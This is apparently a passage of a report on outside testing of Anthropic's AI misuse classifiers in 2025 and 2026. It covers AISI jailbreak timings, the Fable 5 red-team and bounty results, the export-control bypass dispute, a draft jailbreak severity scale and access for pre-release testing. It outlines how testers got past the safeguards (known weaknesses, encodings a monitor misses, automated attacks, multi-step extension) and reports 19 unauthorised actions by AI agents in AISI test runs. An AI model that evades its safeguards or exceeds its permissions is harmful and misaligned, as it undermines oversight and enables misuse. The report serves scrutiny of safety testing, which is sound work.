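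A better classifier design also doesn't protect against faults in the surrounding software. During development and testing, Anthropic found that infrastructure bugs could act as effective jailbreaks, much as OpenAI had found with configuration faults in its own product.

By February 2026, Anthropic had also given lower priority to searching past conversations for missed jailbreaks, because the results had not been useful enough to act on. This made it more dependent on reports of new attacks from the bounty, outside red-teamers and firms that monitor criminal forums.

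In the risk report, Anthropic also wrote that it knew of no universal jailbreak made public since May 2025, so as far as it could tell, its forecast that such jailbreaks would be rare had held. It had fixed all but the most recent of the jailbreaks testers had reported privately, but the fixes had taken longer than it had hoped.

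## How outsiders judged the safeguards, December 2025 to December 2026

In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of research on more than 30 AI systems. The report included how long government experts take to break a company's safeguards, the kind of figure that Anthropic had left out of its September account. AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it had tested.

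### Ten minutes and seven hours

AISI compared two leading models released six months apart and found a universal jailbreak for biological misuse requests in both. The first jailbreak took an expert 10 minutes because a publicly known weakness could still be exploited. The second required a new attack and took over seven hours, about 40 times the effort. AISI expected a novice to need far longer.

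AISI did not name the two models, so the figures cannot be attributed to Claude, but it cited Anthropic's constitutional classifiers as an example of the extra safeguards behind the progress.

The jailbreaks AISI found produced forbidden information almost as accurate as an unguarded model's, whereas most jailbreaks known to Anthropic seemed to make the model less capable. AISI cautioned that its timings are based on whether a model complied, which doesn't establish that a novice could use the answer.

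AISI attributed the improvement to the work companies put into building and testing their defences. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. In data from a public competition, models' scores on GPQA, a test of scientific knowledge, explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks (R² = 0.097). A capable model may even be easier to attack if it understands an encoding that a weaker monitoring model does not, much as in the encoding jailbreak of 2025.

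Companies had put most of that work into biology. The UK AI Security Institute often found it much easier to jailbreak the same model on other subjects, and models answered some malicious requests with no jailbreak at all. This is partly because a monitoring model built for one kind of misuse does nothing about the rest, and partly because a company can block a subject more strictly when few people have a legitimate use for it.

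In February 2026, AISI reported that an automated method had produced universal jailbreaks against the classifiers Anthropic had deployed. Experts had taken months to develop the method. Anthropic replied that it intended the classifiers to stop less skilled attackers, which is consistent with what it said in May 2025, but this reply holds only while such a method is available only to experts. AISI advised companies to look for suspicious patterns across many requests as well as judging each exchange separately.

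### The tests of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work. Claude Fable 5 went to the public, with classifiers to stop people using it for cyberattacks. The classifiers followed the January 2026 design, in which a larger classifier backs up a probe. When the system blocked a request, the request usually went to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 instead.

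Cyberattacks are harder to guard against than biological weapons because defenders and attackers often make the same requests. The earlier tests checked whether a model would answer dangerous questions, but a model can also carry out much of a cyberattack itself by using software tools over many steps. Anthropic therefore trained the classifiers mainly on long tasks of this kind and built most of its tests around them. It chose tasks that its older models could usually complete, so that a failure would reflect the safeguards rather than a lack of ability.

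Anthropic gave AISI the final launch version of the safeguards and published the institute's interim findings in the system card, the technical report that accompanies a new model. Within a few hours, AISI's testers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about offensive hacking, including finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they had extended the jailbreak to longer tasks. It sometimes got the model through several malicious steps, but the testers could not reliably get the model to complete a whole long task. They were still modifying the attack when Fable 5 went on sale and thought it might yet succeed.

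AISI warned that these times did not measure how robust Fable 5 was and were not comparable with its tests of other models, because its testers had worked in a compressed period and had to adapt their methods to long tasks. The times therefore should not be compared with the seven hours in the trends report.

The bounty hunters had much less success. Anthropic and Gray Swan, a company that runs red-teaming contests, held a public bounty on Opus 4.8 with safeguards very similar to Fable 5's. By 5 June it had received about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic equated to roughly 1,000 hours of work. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, though two attacks had each worked on just one of the simpler tasks. A private bounty on Fable 5 itself had drawn 2,000 submissions and no successful jailbreak.

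These results conflict with AISI's less than they appear to. The bounty hunters could not automate their attacks on a large scale, and they could not return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. AISI combined manual work with automated methods and had help from cybersecurity experts. Success in the bounties was also measured by completed tasks, so an attack that only got answers to single questions would not have counted.

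Anthropic also hired specialist firms, which mostly attacked the guarded version of Opus 4.8. Trajectory Labs found a strategy that let the model exploit a vulnerability in the Firefox browser, though the firm needed five days to adapt it from an earlier version of the safeguards to the launch version. The firm then spent about five more days trying to apply AISI's automated method from February. It got some answers to single questions and made limited progress on longer tasks, but found no universal jailbreak. Two other firms, 10a Labs and ALICE, did not get the model to complete any task they tried.

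The most favorable result came from a partner that Anthropic did not name. Fable 5 complied with none of the partner's harmful single requests, even when the partner used 30 publicly known jailbreaks. AISI succeeded within hours on the same kind of request, which illustrates how little testing with a fixed set of old attacks can reveal about a model's resistance to new ones.

AISI also tested Mythos 5 with safeguards off, and the model completed a simulated attack on a company network in six of ten attempts. This result measures the ability that the classifiers on Fable 5 have to hold back, but it doesn't show how well they do so.

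### The export controls of June 2026

Three days after the release, the US government barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

A report by Amazon researchers prompted the order. The researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order gave no details of the government's concern.

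Anthropic called the bypass minor because it gave an attacker nothing new. Less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, a security researcher known for her work on bug bounties, also called the bypass minor.

The argument depends on what Anthropic calls a safety margin. The company sets its classifiers to block many probably harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones get through, and it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Someone can therefore get past a classifier without reaching anything dangerous, and Anthropic classed Amazon's finding as such a case.

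The government's reasons are harder to assess because it published so little about them. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release, according to FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. It was reasonable to take even a minor bypass seriously, since the government testers of 2025 had used software to turn a weak jailbreak into a universal one. That was a reason to investigate quickly, but it is much less clear that it justified withdrawing the model from everyone.

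The government lifted the controls on 30 June and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Anthropic wrote that CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

We know of that verdict through Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in it and didn't give the hours spent, the tasks tested or the success rates. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, publicly confirmed that the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. His statement supports the claim that the government was satisfied, but it doesn't show how hard CAISI had found the safeguards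 to break.

### Why "no universal jailbreak" could be true

In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic wrote that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. By then, AISI had bypassed the safeguards on single questions and on parts of longer tasks. Both can be true because Anthropic had changed what it meant by "universal jailbreak".

The 2025 tests measured how many of eight or ten questions a method could get answered. For Fable 5, Anthropic defined a universal jailbreak as one that unblocks most or all cyber tasks, and many of those tasks require the model to complete a long series of steps. A method that gets good answers but stops working halfway through a task fails this test. It might have passed the 2025 test, though AISI did not report how many questions it tried or how detailed the answers were.

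The newer definition fits the danger better, since automating whole attacks would let one person attack many targets. But it leaves out the help a competent hacker gets from expert answers to single questions, when the hacker can carry out the remaining steps without the model.

Anthropic also wrote on 12 June that it had not received even a narrow jailbreak that was concerning and had led to a harmful result. This claim is harder to accept, because the company's own system card describes how Trajectory Labs exploited the Firefox vulnerability, a task Anthropic had chosen as one it wanted the safeguards to block. Anthropic may have meant only reports made after the launch, or discounted this one because Trajectory Labs had used Opus 4.8, a weaker model.

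On the day of the launch, CyberScoop noticed that the announcement reported no universal jailbreaks but did not say whether testers had found partial ones. They had, but readers had to go to the system card to learn this.

### A scale for jailbreaks

The dispute showed that companies and governments had no agreed way to tell a serious jailbreak from a trivial one. Soon after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), each meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

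Assessors score a jailbreak on four questions and add up the scores:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools already available
- how many different tasks or targets it works on
- how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could obtain the technique

If the first score is zero, the jailbreak is automatically rated CJS-0. Otherwise, the total sets a minimum level. Assessors can raise that level, for instance if the jailbreak will take a long time to fix, but they can't lower it.

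A scale like this could describe AISI's partial jailbreak much better than a yes-or-no label. Its weak point is the first question, because the answer depends on what other models can do at the time. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw. This would have been serious in December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw, but the same jailbreak would score zero today. The jailbreak Amazon found would presumably score zero too, going by Anthropic's account of it. The reasoning is sound, but it means Anthropic proposed a scale that gives little weight to a jailbreak that had cost it two and a half weeks of sales.

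Anthropic soon changed its own rules in the same direction. It gave its next Opus model, Opus 5, nearly the same safeguards as Fable 5, but allowed it to look for vulnerabilities in source code. It also allows this for Fable 5.1, released on 1 September. Anthropic now permits much of what Amazon's researchers had needed a bypass to get, though it still aims to stop its models from writing exploits.

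### Who can check the claims

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak of Fable 5.1. If "critical" means what it does in the draft scale, this claim covers only the highest of the five levels. The claim is weaker than the one Anthropic made in June, because a fairly broad jailbreak could still be rated "high". The card covers robustness tests by Anthropic and outside testers but, unlike the card for Fable 5, has no separate section for AISI's findings.

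Outsiders can do little to verify such statements. Researchers at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared the Fable 5 card with earlier ones and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that nobody outside the company can reproduce several of its strongest benchmark results, because they depend on internal testing software, large computing budgets or settings the public can't use. The researchers also thought the card reported some declines in safety under a reassuring headline. They found similar problems at the other two companies, but judged Anthropic more open than either about how its models compared with competitors' and about test material that had leaked into training data.

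Their criticism concerns benchmarks and presentation, not the jailbreak tests in particular. The jailbreak tests are probably even harder to check, since publishing the tasks and the successful attacks would help attackers, so checking them falls to testers who can see the details in private. The best known of these testers lost some of its access in September 2026.

The Financial Times reported that Anthropic did not give Mythos 5.1 to AISI before releasing it, although it gave the model to comparable American organisations. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* adds that this was the first time a company had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, and that Anthropic had not explained why. The British government replied that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

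The report concerned Mythos 5.1, the version with looser safeguards, so the immediate loss may have been to tests of the model's capabilities. AISI's latest published work on the model's predecessor was a test of this kind. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) describes 122 test runs in which AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents, 17 of them involving Mythos 5. AISI had switched off the cyber safeguards for those runs, so they are not evidence about the classifiers. Ticong also notes that testing before a launch gives a company the chance to change its safeguards before release in response to the findings, which later testing can't do.

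TNW suggested that Anthropic's next major launch would show whether the exclusion was an exception. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and AISI again appears to have been excluded. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to hold back their new models until American authorities had tested them. An official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. That could also explain the Mythos 5.1 decision, but neither Anthropic nor the government has confirmed it.

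The administration withdrew the request in October, The Straits Times reported, citing the Telegraph. The companies may therefore give AISI early access again, but they are not obliged to. Anthropic's June promises, which include early access to its safeguards as well as its models, were to the US government. The company released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, again with what its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) calls strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards.

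Miles Brundage, who formerly worked on policy at OpenAI, called the Mythos 5.1 decision a "worrying precedent" and said that AISI had more capacity overall than CAISI. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute that depends on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth", so governments should make independent safety testing compulsory.
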